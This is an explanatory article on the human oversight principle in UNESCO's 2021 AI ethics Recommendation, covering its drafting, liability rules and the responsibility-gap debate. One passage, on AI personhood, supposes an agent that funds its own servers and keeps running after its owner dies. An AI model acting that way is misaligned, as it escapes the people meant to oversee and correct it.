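# Human oversight and determination in the UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI

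## The 2021 Recommendation and its principle on human oversight

Human oversight and determination is one of ten principles in UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021), an international standard that 193 states adopted on 23 November 2021. The principle, set out in paragraphs 35 and 36, is mainly that people and organisations, never the AI system, carry the final responsibility for what the system does, and that people should as a rule not leave life and death decisions to it. The Recommendation does not bind the states that adopted it, so whether the principle has any effect depends on what governments choose to do.

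### UNESCO and the legal status of its recommendations

UNESCO, the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization, is a specialised UN agency based in Paris. It is best known for its list of World Heritage sites, but it also sets international standards in its fields. The General Conference, the assembly of all member states, adopts these standards. A Director-General heads the permanent staff.

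The General Conference can adopt a standard as a convention or as a recommendation. A convention is a treaty that legally binds the governments that ratify it. A recommendation needs no ratification. Under UNESCO's rules of procedure for these instruments, it sets out "principles and norms" for dealing with a question internationally and asks states to take the legislative or other steps needed to apply them at home. A convention needs a two-thirds majority to pass, while a recommendation needs only a simple majority. If a draft convention wins a simple majority but not two thirds, the Conference may turn it into a draft recommendation.

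In November 2019, before drafting began, the General Conference asked the Director-General for an instrument "in the form of a recommendation". States had already chosen the weaker form, so the AI text is not a failed treaty. Over the next two years, 24 independent experts wrote a first draft and governments negotiated changes to it. The Conference adopted the text at its next ordinary session, in November 2021, which was the earliest possible date because the rules forbid a vote on an instrument at the session that requests it.

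The Recommendation's operative clause closely follows the definition in the rules but adds the words "on a voluntary basis". It says that states should apply the provisions through appropriate steps that fit their own constitutional practice. Many later paragraphs use strong verbs, and some use "must", but this clause applies to all of them. A state that ignores them breaks no treaty. The final paragraph also leaves existing international law unchanged, so a government with duties under a human rights treaty keeps them, whatever it does about the Recommendation.

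Under UNESCO's rules, member states "shall submit" special reports on the action they have taken to give effect to a recommendation, just as they do for conventions. The first reports are due before the next ordinary session of the General Conference. The Conference may request more reports later, and it publishes its comments in general reports. The articles on reporting set no penalty for governments that take no action or send no report.

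How much pressure this puts on governments is debatable. The Right to Education Initiative, a human rights organisation that follows UNESCO's standards on schooling, describes the agency's education recommendations as non-binding but holds that states are "politically and morally obliged" to implement them. The AI Recommendation has the same legal form, so the same reasoning should apply. Gabriela Ramos, then UNESCO's Assistant Director-General for social and human sciences, went further in the foreword to a booklet of key facts from UNESCO (2023), writing that the Recommendation "clearly signals the end of the 'self-regulatory model'" in AI. This can only be a statement of intent, because a voluntary text cannot stop companies from regulating themselves. That would take national laws, which the Recommendation asks states to pass.

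### Which states it covers

UNESCO describes the adoption as "by acclamation by 193 Member States", meaning that the Conference approved the text without a counted vote. No government objected strongly enough to force a vote, but acclamation leaves no record of how strongly any particular government supported the text.

The United States was not among the 193 member states. The first Trump administration had decided in 2017 to withdraw, and the country left at the end of 2018, along with Israel. According to UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025), this was the second American withdrawal, after one under Ronald Reagan in 1984 that lasted about two decades. The United States rejoined in 2023 under Joe Biden, bringing the membership to 194.

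On 22 July 2025 the second Trump administration notified UNESCO that the United States would leave again, effective 31 December 2026. The State Department confirmed to reporters that the country remains a full member until then, according to Axios' *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes* (2025). On 30 September 2026, 环球网's *美国将退出”！已正式通知欧洲委员会* (2026) still listed UNESCO among the bodies that Washington had announced it would quit. The United States is therefore still a member as of early December 2026.

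According to UN News, the White House cited "divisive social and cultural causes", UNESCO's attention to the UN's development goals, and its admission of Palestine as a member state, reasons that had little to do with AI. The United States supplied about eight per cent of the agency's budget at the time of the announcement. Nicaragua also announced its withdrawal in 2025, angered by a press freedom prize (AP, *Nicaragua is quitting a UN agency over a press freedom award*).

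The American exit from UNESCO has a limited effect on the Recommendation. The text never bound the United States, which had no part in adopting it and came within its terms only by rejoining in 2023. The exit ends the government's place among the states that UNESCO asks for reports and offers help. UNESCO also directs its ethical guidance at "all AI actors, including the public and private sectors", with no condition about where they are based, so the guidance still applies to American AI companies, though it remains voluntary.

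### How the text is built

The Recommendation has a preamble and 141 numbered paragraphs. Most of its substance is in three parts, ordered from the general to the practical.

| Layer | Paragraphs | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Four values | 13–24 | Human rights and human dignity; flourishing of the environment and ecosystems; diversity and inclusiveness; peaceful, just and interconnected societies |
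| Ten principles | 25–47 | Proportionality and do no harm; safety and security; fairness and non-discrimination; sustainability; privacy and data protection; human oversight and determination; transparency and explainability; responsibility and accountability; awareness and literacy; multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance and collaboration |
| Eleven policy areas | 50–130 | Assessing ethical impact; governance and stewardship; data; international cooperation and development; the environment; gender; culture; research and education; information and communication; labour and the economy; health and social well-being |

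UNESCO describes the Recommendation's values as "motivating ideals", its principles as more concrete statements of those values, and its policy areas as actions for governments based on both. Human oversight has no policy area of its own. Its practical consequences are spread across the chapters on governance and health, so a ministry that reads only the chapter closest to its work could miss most of them.

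The Recommendation acknowledges in paragraph 11 that its principles may conflict in practice, and calls for weighing them case by case, with respect for human rights and proportionality. Human oversight has no priority over other principles such as safety, so if a machine were safer when nobody could override it, a government would have to weigh the two.

In paragraph 49, UNESCO itself undertakes to develop two tools for states that want them. The Readiness Assessment measures how well prepared a country is to apply the Recommendation. The Ethical Impact Assessment examines a single AI system and its likely effects on people.

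UNESCO deliberately defines AI loosely, reasoning that a fixed definition would become outdated. It describes AI systems as able to "process data and information in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour", typically with some element of reasoning, learning, perception, prediction, planning or control. They work "with varying degrees of autonomy". This definition is broad enough to cover a chatbot, a program that scores loan applications and the software of a driverless car.

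The life cycle of an AI system begins with research and design and ends with the system's disassembly and termination. In between, it includes developing, financing, selling, using, maintaining and monitoring the system. An AI actor is any natural person (a human being) or legal person (such as a company, university or public body) involved in at least one of those stages. The text's examples include programmers, data scientists, business enterprises and end-users.

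The definition of an AI actor is very broad. It covers an investor who finances a system, a clerk who uses it at work, and a state when it buys or runs AI. The Recommendation addresses governments in that role as well as in their role as lawmakers. The definition excludes the AI system itself because it is neither a natural nor a legal person.

### Paragraphs 35 and 36

The principle consists of four sentences, which contain five separate propositions.

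Under paragraph 35, states should ensure that ethical and legal responsibility can always be attributed to "physical persons or to existing legal entities", both at every stage of an AI system's life cycle and in cases of remedy, where a person who has suffered harm seeks to have it put right. UNESCO's booklet gives the example of a bank that lets an AI system assess a customer's finances and decide on a loan. If no person checks the result, a mistake may go unnoticed, and if no person can take ultimate responsibility for the decision, the customer has no clear way to appeal. Paragraph 35 addresses the second problem by asking states to ensure that the customer, or a court, can hold a person or an organisation responsible.

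*Oversight is individual and public.* The next sentence widens supervision to include "not only" oversight by individuals but also "inclusive public oversight, as appropriate". Individual oversight usually means that a person watches a system at work and can step in. UNESCO does not define public oversight here, but paragraph 62 gives data protection authorities, sector regulators and other public bodies as examples. These bodies should monitor the effects of AI that states acquire for sensitive uses such as policing, welfare and health care. The sentence on public oversight begins as an inference from the one before it. If responsibility can rest with institutions as well as individuals, it makes sense for supervision to involve institutions too.

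Paragraph 36 of the Recommendation accepts that people will sometimes choose to rely on AI "for reasons of efficacy", meaning because it does the job well. People may let AI systems act as well as decide, but "the decision to cede control in limited contexts remains that of humans". A bank may thus let software approve small loans without an employee looking at each one, provided that people at the bank have chosen to work that way. The paragraph does not specify how limited a context has to be.

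*Ultimate responsibility stays with people.* However much control people give up, an AI system "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". This is the only one of the five propositions that uses the word "never", and it has no exception. The bank in the example remains answerable for every loan its software refuses, including those no employee saw.

The paragraph's last sentence restricts the permission to hand over control: "As a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems." The words "as a rule" leave room for exceptions, but the paragraph doesn't name any or explain which decisions count as matters of life and death.

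The heading of the principle joins two ideas that are easily confused. Oversight means that a person or a public body watches what a system does and can respond. The Recommendation does not define "determination", which appears in the heading but not in the text of paragraphs 35 and 36. It is best read as a person making the final decision. A hospital whose staff audited a diagnostic system every month but let it decide each case alone would have oversight without human determination. Responsibility is a third idea, since an organisation can be liable for a decision that it neither made nor watched. Of the three, responsibility is worded most firmly in the two paragraphs.

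The principle is mainly about human responsibility, as UNESCO's own short version shows. The booklet reduces the principle to one sentence, which says that states should ensure that AI systems "do not displace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". It omits the permission to cede control and the rule on life-and-death decisions.

Several other paragraphs of the Recommendation extend the principle. Paragraph 26 calls for "final human determination" where decisions are irreversible, hard to reverse or may involve life and death. Paragraph 38 calls for a staff member who can review and correct a decision that affects someone's rights, and paragraph 63 calls for human oversight when courts use AI. Paragraph 68 would deny AI systems legal personality, and paragraph 123(e) reserves the final decision on diagnosis and treatment for humans. Paragraph 127 would let users refuse to deal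 with an AI system that imitates a living being and ask for a person instead.

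## How the wording changed between 2020 and 2021

Most of the principle on human oversight dates from the experts' first text in May 2020, before any government had negotiated it. That text already let people cede control to AI in limited contexts and kept ultimate responsibility with humans. The rule on life and death decisions came later. The experts had put one version in paragraph 26 by September 2020, and a second version was in paragraph 36 by June 2021.

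### Who wrote the drafts

UNESCO's Director-General appointed the expert group in March 2020, drawing its 24 members from all the agency's regions. The group had to work online because of the pandemic. It started from a background paper dated 10 April, UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), which listed possible principles but contained no draft paragraphs. By 15 May the group had produced UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020).

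UNESCO consulted the public on that version from June to August. An online questionnaire drew more than 800 responses, over 500 people joined regional meetings, and about 500 more took part in workshops. Together, the participants made more than 50,000 comments. The experts revised the text between August and early September to produce UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), dated 7 September.

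From then on, governments and UNESCO staff were responsible for the text. By the end of 2020, 48 member states and two observers had sent written comments, which the staff worked into the draft in January and February 2021. UNESCO's *Final report on the draft text of the Recommendation* (2021) records that the new draft went to member states in March, before a two-session meeting of government experts.

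UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), by Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia, describes the negotiations. About 300 participants represented 102 states, and there were 49 observers, including the United States, which was not then a UNESCO member. States agreed to discuss only amendments that were important to them, concerned substance and preserved the effectiveness of "this non-binding instrument". Even so, the first session, from 26 to 30 April, covered only a small part of the text and did not reach paragraph 26.

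The chair, Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait, therefore arranged consultations between the sessions. Over three weeks, 130 experts from 70 countries spent 12 days and more than 40 hours on paragraphs 26 to 134, for which states had proposed over 300 amendments. This averaged little more than twenty minutes a paragraph, though some took hours. The consultations could not make decisions, but the second session, from 21 to 25 June, approved most paragraphs as the consultations had left them. Paragraphs 35 and 36, on human oversight, were among those discussed, so governments did most of their bargaining over them in talks that about a third of UNESCO's members attended. The approved text, UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), is dated 25 June.

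Global Partners Digital, an organisation that works on human rights in digital policy, commented on the March draft on 30 April 2021. Its comment, *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), quotes the draft's clause on life and death decisions, which had not changed since September 2020.

| Text | Control, responsibility and oversight | Life and death decisions |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO working document, 10 April 2020 | A possible principle of "human control at all times", with a note that control could sometimes be "detrimental" | No draft clause |
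| UNESCO first version, 15 May 2020 | People "would have to share control"; AI is "never to replace ultimate human responsibility"; "public oversight" | Nothing in the principles |
| UNESCO first draft, 7 September 2020 | People "would have to rely on AI systems"; AI "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability"; "public oversight, as appropriate" | Paragraph 26: "final human determination should apply" |
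| Draft sent to states, March 2021 | GPD quotes only the clause on life and death | Same clause as in September |
| UNESCO approved text, 25 June 2021 | People "would choose to rely on AI systems"; same words on ultimate responsibility; "inclusive public oversight, as appropriate" | Paragraph 26 also covers irreversible decisions; paragraph 36 adds that "as a rule" people should not cede such decisions |

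### From constant control to limited delegation

The largest shift away from human control came between April and May 2020, before the public or governments had commented. UNESCO's working document summarised a 2019 study by COMEST, an independent commission that advises the agency on the ethics of science. COMEST's principle of autonomy required human control "at all times". According to a note beside it, human control could do harm in some situations. Elsewhere, UNESCO observed that constant control may not be possible, so a principle of human control would depend on settling who bears the consequences and on "necessary and sufficient conditions" for control.

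The experts took up half of this advice. In UNESCO's first version, they made sure that a person or an existing legal entity could always be held to account, and they accepted that people might have to share control "for reasons of efficacy". But they allowed people to cede control "in limited contexts" without setting conditions or defining the limits, and that phrase stayed the same in every later revision. The vagueness of paragraph 36 therefore came from the experts and not from a compromise by governments, though governments did not remove it when they had the chance.

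The experts had firmer wording to draw on. The working document quoted UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions, which wanted legal persons to keep control of machines and responsibility for them "at all times". COMEST's earlier report on robots said that human beings should "always be in the loop" and suggested means such as an off switch. A survey of AI ethics documents by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center found principles on human control in 69% of them. It summarized these principles as requiring that important decisions "remain subject to human review", a rule that would have covered far more than life-and-death decisions.

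The working document may also explain the undefined word "determination" in the principle's heading. It reproduced the AI principles adopted in 2019 by the G20 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Those principles include safeguards "such as capacity for human determination". The heading "Human oversight and determination" first appeared in the May version, five weeks after the working document. If the experts took the word from those principles, it came from a text about humans being able to decide, which is a weaker requirement than humans making every decision.

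### What the experts changed after the public consultation

The September draft is firmer than the May version about responsibility and looser about what AI is for. The experts changed "should" to "must" in the statement that it should always be possible to attribute responsibility, and they added accountability to the responsibility that AI can never replace. They also dropped a sentence under which people should build and use AI systems to assist humans in deciding and acting, and wrote instead that humans "can resort to AI systems in decision-making and acting". The new wording leaves room for a system to make the decision itself rather than only help a person make it. The change from "share control" to "rely on" in the same revision also suggests a larger role for AI.

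This revision also qualified public oversight with the words "as appropriate", which let each government judge when such oversight is needed. The experts had attached no condition to it in May.

Despite these losses, the text gained a rule at the end of paragraph 26 that requires "final human determination" in situations that involve life and death decisions. The experts put it under proportionality, the principle that an AI method should suit its aim and context. It was the first rule in any of the drafts to require a human to make a particular kind of decision.

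UN agencies had asked for a clearer principle of proportionality. The UN High-Level Committee on Programmes' *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group* (2020), a joint comment on the May version, called it "a solid foundation" but asked for several concepts to be explained. The committee did not discuss the principle of human oversight by name. Its closest remarks were about accountability, where it asked for monitoring throughout a system's life, with less emphasis on the early stages. It warned that even an accurate algorithm can do harm in the wrong setting, such as when automated welfare decisions keep people in need from dealing properly with a case worker.

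The September draft was closer to what the committee wanted. Responsibility now covered "any stage of the life cycle", and a separate paragraph called for oversight and audit throughout it. But the committee's paper was one comment among tens of thousands, so it is impossible to credit it with either change. The experts also did not address the welfare example at this stage, since losing contact with a case worker is rarely a matter of life and death.

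### What changed by June 2021

UNESCO's staff and governments each revised the September draft once before the text was approved. Geingos's report explains some of the changes, but not most of those in paragraphs 35 and 36.

Changing "would have to rely" to "would choose to rely" makes reliance on AI a deliberate act. This fits the next clause, which treats ceding control as a human decision, and makes it harder for a hospital or a ministry to claim that it had no alternative. A small drawback is that the new wording no longer implies that people should turn to AI when they need it. But neither text made necessity a condition, so the change probably improved the principle overall.

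The September 2020 draft stated that it "must always be possible" to attribute responsibility, while the text UNESCO approved in 2021 states that "Member States should ensure" that it is possible. "Should" is weaker than "must", but the approved text names who should act, so a citizen or journalist can ask a particular government what it has done. The approved text also extends the duty to cases of remedy. Because the Recommendation is not legally binding, these two additions matter more than the loss of "must".

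The word "inclusive" adds little to public oversight. It suggests that more people should take part, but "as appropriate" still follows. Paragraph 12, on trustworthiness, also became less specific about who should do the monitoring. The September version called for monitoring by governments, companies, "independent civil society" and others. The June version requires "thorough monitoring by the relevant stakeholders as appropriate", so a government can decide that independent groups are not relevant. States did agree to keep a reference to protecting whistle-blowers in paragraph 43, although Russia and Iran objected that their laws make no such distinction.

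The September draft gave people "the right to be aware" when an algorithm is behind a decision. According to UNESCO's rapporteur, some governments wanted to reserve the word "right" for those listed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the others agreed to remove it here. Under paragraph 38, people should now be "fully informed" instead. But the paragraph also adds a staff member who can correct a decision. The welfare claimant in the UN committee's example would surely benefit more from a person with power to change the result than from a right to be aware.

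Paragraph 26 changed most. The September 2020 draft required a human to make the final decision only where life and death were at stake. The approved text adds decisions whose impact is "irreversible or difficult to reverse", which could cover demolishing a house or removing a child from a family, even when nobody's life is in danger. The rule applies where decisions "are understood" to have such an impact, but the text doesn't specify whose understanding counts. States also added that nobody should use AI for social scoring (rating people on their general behaviour) or mass surveillance, so putting a human in charge would not make those uses acceptable.

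In its April comment, GPD had asked for a broader requirement. It called life and death "a very narrow set of circumstances" and argued that a human decision should be required, or at least available, wherever AI seriously affects human rights, such as in the sentencing of a convicted offender. For less serious cases, where a human decision may not be feasible, it still wanted oversight and accountability. It also complained that the draft buried human oversight among roughly a hundred policy recommendations, some of them about museums and training for artists.

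The June text meets part of this demand. Years spent in prison can't be restored, so a long sentence should fall under the widened paragraph 26. A refused benefit or a rejected job application may not fall under it, because an official can often reverse the decision. For those decisions, the only safeguard is the reviewer in paragraph 38.

### Who proposed the sentence on life and death

The "as a rule" sentence that ends paragraph 36 was added between the September draft and the approved text. The records do not show who proposed it, and UNESCO's rapporteur never mentions it. She usually named states that asked for their views to go on record, as Russia, Iran, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Poland and Morocco did on other points. None of them did so here, which suggests that the sentence drew little objection.

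The date the sentence was added is also uncertain. UNESCO's staff could have added it in early 2021, when they incorporated states' written comments, or governments could have proposed it from April onwards. GPD's two comments make the later date more likely. In April, GPD criticised the draft for saying too little about human decisions and quoted only the clause from paragraph 26. On 3 August 2021, after the negotiations, it welcomed the "as a rule" sentence as an improvement. GPD was looking for this kind of language, so it would probably have noticed the sentence in April if the draft had included it.

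In that second comment, GPD described the final text as "less restrictive" in its approach to human decisions, but added that the language "isn't strong enough". It wanted human decisions and oversight wherever AI may produce legal effects or serious consequences for human rights. The criticism is fair, but GPD praised the wrong sentence. The new words in paragraph 36 cover the same life and death decisions as before, and "as a rule" allows exceptions that paragraph 26 does not mention. They do make the rule more prominent, since a reader who looks up human oversight now finds it there. Paragraph 26 is where the scope widened, but in its second comment GPD credited that paragraph only for its words on social scoring and mass surveillance.

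### Weapons and the voluntary clause

Two changes outside the principle affect its scope. Paragraph 2(c) lists ethical issues that AI raises. In the September draft the list ended with "weaponization", but the approved list omits that word and includes "security and policing" and "dual use", a term for technology with both civilian and military uses. States also added wording that limits the whole Recommendation to issues within UNESCO's mandate. They rejected Iran's proposals on "unilateral coercive measures", meaning sanctions, because most of them thought that questions of international law and security were outside that mandate. The rapporteur gives no reason for the removal of "weaponization", but a wish to avoid arms control would explain it.

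Paragraphs 35 and 36 do not exempt weapons, so on their face they still cover them. But a defence ministry can now argue more easily that the text was never about its systems. The 2019 COMEST study was stricter, stating in its remarks on peace that AI "should never operate out of human control". Unlike a defence ministry, a police force now has a weaker argument that it falls outside the text than it had in September.

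Russia proposed the words "on a voluntary basis" to underline that the Recommendation is not binding. Several states thought this obvious, but all accepted the addition. It had no legal effect, but it did affect the negotiations. States resisted weakening the next clause, on the role of business, too far, partly because the clause before it now contained the word "voluntary". When Russia and Iran wanted the paragraph on open data to refer to domestic law, the majority objected on similar grounds, that the Recommendation was non-binding anyway.

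The clause on business still became softer. In the September text, states were to "ensure assumption of responsibilities" by companies and others, but by June they were to engage these groups so that they "play their respective roles".

### The dispute over legal personality

UNESCO's rapporteur mentions the principle of human oversight and determination only once, in her account of paragraph 68. That paragraph would deny AI systems legal personality, the status that lets a company own property and answer for its debts in court. During the consultations between the sessions, states reached what she called a "strong consensus" to keep this ban in order to uphold the principle. They evidently thought that if an AI system could be liable in its own name, the people behind it might escape liability.

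Japan asked the others not to "close the door" on legal personality for AI, saying that there was no international consensus on it and that the question might become relevant in the future. Japan had supported the project by paying for the background paper of April 2020 and helping to pay for the second session, and it did not block the consensus. The rapporteur's report recorded its comment, and the ban stayed in the Recommendation without qualification.

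## Keeping responsibility with people and legal entities

The first half of the principle is meant to ensure that a court, a regulator or an injured person can always find someone to hold to account for what an AI system did. The Recommendation deals fairly well with who should pay compensation. It is weaker on who deserves the blame, and it contains no method for dividing responsibility among people and organisations that contributed to the same mistake.

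In a hypothetical welfare case, a ministry buys an AI system that scores benefit claims for signs of fraud. The system flags an honest claimant, an official confirms the flag, and the ministry stops the claimant's payments.

### Who answers for the wrong flag

Paragraph 35 sets this goal, and paragraph 42 adds a rule for deciding who is responsible. Responsibility and liability for decisions "based in any way on an AI system" should ultimately fall on AI actors "corresponding to their role in the life cycle". The words "in any way" help the claimant because they prevent the developer from avoiding responsibility by arguing that its product only gave advice, and the ministry from doing so by blaming the product.

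The developer, the ministry and the official are all AI actors. The official is an end-user, a group the definition explicitly lists. Each controlled something different, and each has a plausible defence.

| AI actor | What it controlled | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Design, training data, the balance between missed fraud and false alarms | The ministry knew the error rate and promised that staff would check every flag |
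| Ministry | The purchase, the score that triggers a flag, staffing and training | It bought a tested product and put a person in charge of each decision |
| Official | The confirmation of this one flag | The system gave a score without reasons, and the ministry allowed a few minutes per file |

Each defence shifts the blame to another party in the table, and paragraph 42 doesn't settle the dispute, because it refers to each party's "role" without setting that party's share of responsibility. It also does not specify whether the claimant can recover the full loss from one party and leave that party to pursue the others, whether the claimant must prove carelessness, or whether an employee who followed instructions has any protection. Paragraph 35 asks for responsibility to be attributed to people "or" to existing legal entities, so a state could comply by holding only the official responsible.

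UNESCO leaves these choices to national law, asking states in paragraph 68 to introduce liability rules "where necessary" or clarify the ones they have. One state could make the ministry pay for every benefit it wrongly stops, regardless of fault. Another could require the claimant to prove that the official was negligent. Both laws fit paragraph 68, but under the second many claimants would get nothing, and the ministry would have less reason to buy a more accurate system.

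Any such law depends on evidence, which paragraph 43 addresses by calling for audits and for designs that make a system's workings traceable. In the welfare case, an investigator would need to know which version of the system produced the score, what data it used, where the ministry had set the threshold and what the official saw on the screen. Without those records, nobody could tell a design flaw from a badly chosen threshold or a careless check. Paragraph 43 doesn't specify which records to keep or for how long, so a ministry that wants to keep its liability unclear has some room to do so.

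### Responsibility without control

A ministry can be responsible for decisions that nobody controls, just as a bank is liable for loans that no employee saw. If a ministry removed the official and let the system stop payments by itself, parliament could still make the ministry liable for every error. The claimant would then know whom to sue, and the ministry could afford to pay damages. The state would have met paragraph 35's requirement for attribution, even though no person could have intervened before the payments stopped.

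Conversely, an official might have full power to overrule the system while the law shields both the official and the ministry from any claim. The official would control each decision, but nobody would answer for it, and the state would fall short of paragraph 35.

Liability can still encourage control, since a ministry that pays for errors may decide that checking flags is cheaper than compensating people. But it may also find compensation cheaper, especially if few claimants complain. A government that wants a person to look at each case has to require that directly. The attribution rule does not require it, although other parts of the Recommendation do for some decisions.

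### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can justly bear responsibility for certain machines. Matthias made this argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starting from the view that people are responsible only for what they control, meaning that they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through the operating manual. If the machine works as the manual describes, the user is responsible for the results. Otherwise, the maker is responsible.

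A machine that keeps learning after delivery upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagined a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, who misses an important meeting as a result. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. The error is also not a defect in the usual sense, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face cases where nobody can fairly be held responsible.

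Another of Matthias's examples is closer to the welfare case. A program for diagnosing lung cancer almost never misses a cancer, but it raises more false alarms as a result. Matthias thought it unjust to blame the programmer for a false alarm, because the programmer had chosen the less dangerous kind of error and the machine's limits were known. A fraud system that misses little fraud involves the same trade-off. But a cancer patient both benefits from a cautious test and bears its false alarms, while in the welfare case the ministry gets the savings and honest claimants bear the false alarms. This makes it much easier to blame whoever set the balance.

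In a footnote, Matthias dismissed the obvious remedy of having an expert check each result. The cancer program was meant for places that had no expert, and if every machine could have one, nobody would need the machine. This argument is less convincing for welfare, because the ministry's system sorts all the claims so that officials need to examine only the flagged ones. A proper check is therefore feasible, and a ministry that chooses not to pay for one can be held responsible for that choice.

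In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied a similar argument to weapons that choose their own targets. He asked who would be guilty if such a weapon deliberately bombed soldiers who were trying to surrender. He argued that the programmers could not control what an autonomous machine would decide, and compared blaming them to blaming parents for the acts of grown children. The machine could not be guilty either, because punishment requires something that can suffer. That leaves the commanding officer, but Sparrow objected that officers would sometimes be "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher, 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*).

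Sparrow also thought that requiring human approval of each attack would solve the problem for a while, but that the speed of combat would push militaries to drop the requirement. Even with approval, he argued, the problem returns when a pilot relies on an AI system to tell friend from foe. The welfare official is in much the same position, making the final decision on the claim with little to go on besides the system's score.

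AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, make responsibility harder to assign. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes how an agent's behaviour can result from a company's standing instructions, a user's request, the model's own output, and information from tools and other agents. Users, developers and deployers each have only partial control over it.

To close the responsibility gap, Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose a "blank check", by which a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility for whatever the machines do. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, would spread responsibility through the military chain of command. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) instead calls the gap a "mirage", arguing that a system either has the full capacity to follow norms or bears no responsibility.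 It assigns separate duties to designers, deployers and the operators who must verify results. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes a wider debate between "fatalists", who hold that nothing can close the gap, and "deflationists", who think existing institutions can absorb the uncertainty.

Schulzke's proposal is closest to paragraph 42 because both divide responsibility by role. It suits a ministry, which has a hierarchy like an army's, but it doesn't cover a developer outside that hierarchy. A blank check from the minister would satisfy paragraph 35 more simply and give claimants a named person to hold responsible. But this would help them little unless the minister's acceptance of responsibility came with a duty to pay.

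The responsibility gap matters less for law than for ethics. Matthias mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. A state can make a ministry pay for errors that nobody could have predicted, without finding anyone guilty. But paragraph 35 says that *ethical* responsibility must always be attributable too, and a law cannot make a person blameworthy. This rarely matters in the welfare case, because people chose the threshold and decided how much time officials would get. But states cannot always meet the requirement for an agent that changes a great deal after release.

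### When the nearest person takes the blame

The opposite danger is that the wrong person gets the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

Her main examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled a stall they should have been able to correct. French investigators listed several causes, including the aircraft's feedback to the crew and the crew's training, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other planes. Elish also points to a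 US aviation rule that makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. Courts have consistently upheld the rule, although software now does much of the flying.

In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. A preliminary federal report later found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's automatic braking was switched off while Uber's system was driving.

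The welfare official could easily end up in the same position. The official's name is on the decision, while the developer's choices are hidden in a contract. Under Paragraph 42, the official could argue that a small role should mean a small share of responsibility. But UNESCO ties responsibility to role and never mentions control, and a ministry could describe the official's role as "final decision-maker". The duty to verify in *Agency and Architectural Limits* has the same weakness, because it is fair only if operators have the time and information to carry it out.

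Elish doesn't claim that this always happens. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, months of inquiry had already placed the fault with the manufacturer. She writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside.

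A faulty fraud system would probably fail more like the Therac-25 than like a plane crash, with errors building up slowly across many claimants. That gives investigators time to trace them to the ministry or the developer. The official is most likely to be blamed when one shocking case reaches the news before anyone has seen the pattern. Some officials will deserve part of the blame, for example if they confirmed flags without opening the file. Even then, people tend to follow a machine's advice, and a ministry that relied on their checks should have planned for that.

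### Legal personality for AI

Paragraph 68 rules out letting an AI system answer for itself when no human can fairly take the blame. It does so by banning legal personality for AI systems, a ban that Japan questioned during the negotiations. Without it, an AI system with legal personality would count as one of the "natural or legal persons" with whom the paragraph places ultimate responsibility. The word "existing" before "legal entities" in paragraph 35 also excludes AI systems, at least if it refers to the kinds of entity that existed in 2021.

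Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, make the most practical case for holding AI systems themselves responsible. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, so an AI system could be sued without having a vote or any claim to consciousness. Their central example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies, leaving anyone it then harms with nobody to sue.

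They find a precedent in maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. In the same way, a court could seize an agent's money or shut down its software. They also suggest registered capital or insurance, modelled on the *peculium*, a fund that Roman slave owners gave their slaves to do business with, which capped the owners' liability.

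Leibo and colleagues consider the simpler solution of requiring every AI system to have a human or corporate owner who is accountable for it. They think it would fail because owners can die or hide, and because an owner who is present can argue that they neither controlled nor foresaw what the agent did. The second reason is weak, because a law can make owners liable whether or not they foresaw the harm, and paragraph 68 already allows such a law. The first reason is stronger, because a duty to name an owner does not help a victim when the named owner no longer exists.

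Their remedy also has problems. A ship is valuable and can be in only one port at a time, whereas software is easy to copy and an agent's account may be empty by the time a court reaches it. A capped fund also leaves victims to bear any loss above the cap. Required insurance would help, but a state can require insurance without making the AI system a person. Matthias noted that societies already use insurance and taxes to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. A public fund could compensate the victims of ownerless agents in the same way, but it would not meet paragraph 35 either, because paying for harm is different from being responsible for it.

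In the welfare case, giving the AI system legal personality would only make things worse. The ministry and the developer are both easy to find, and they would have one more party to blame.

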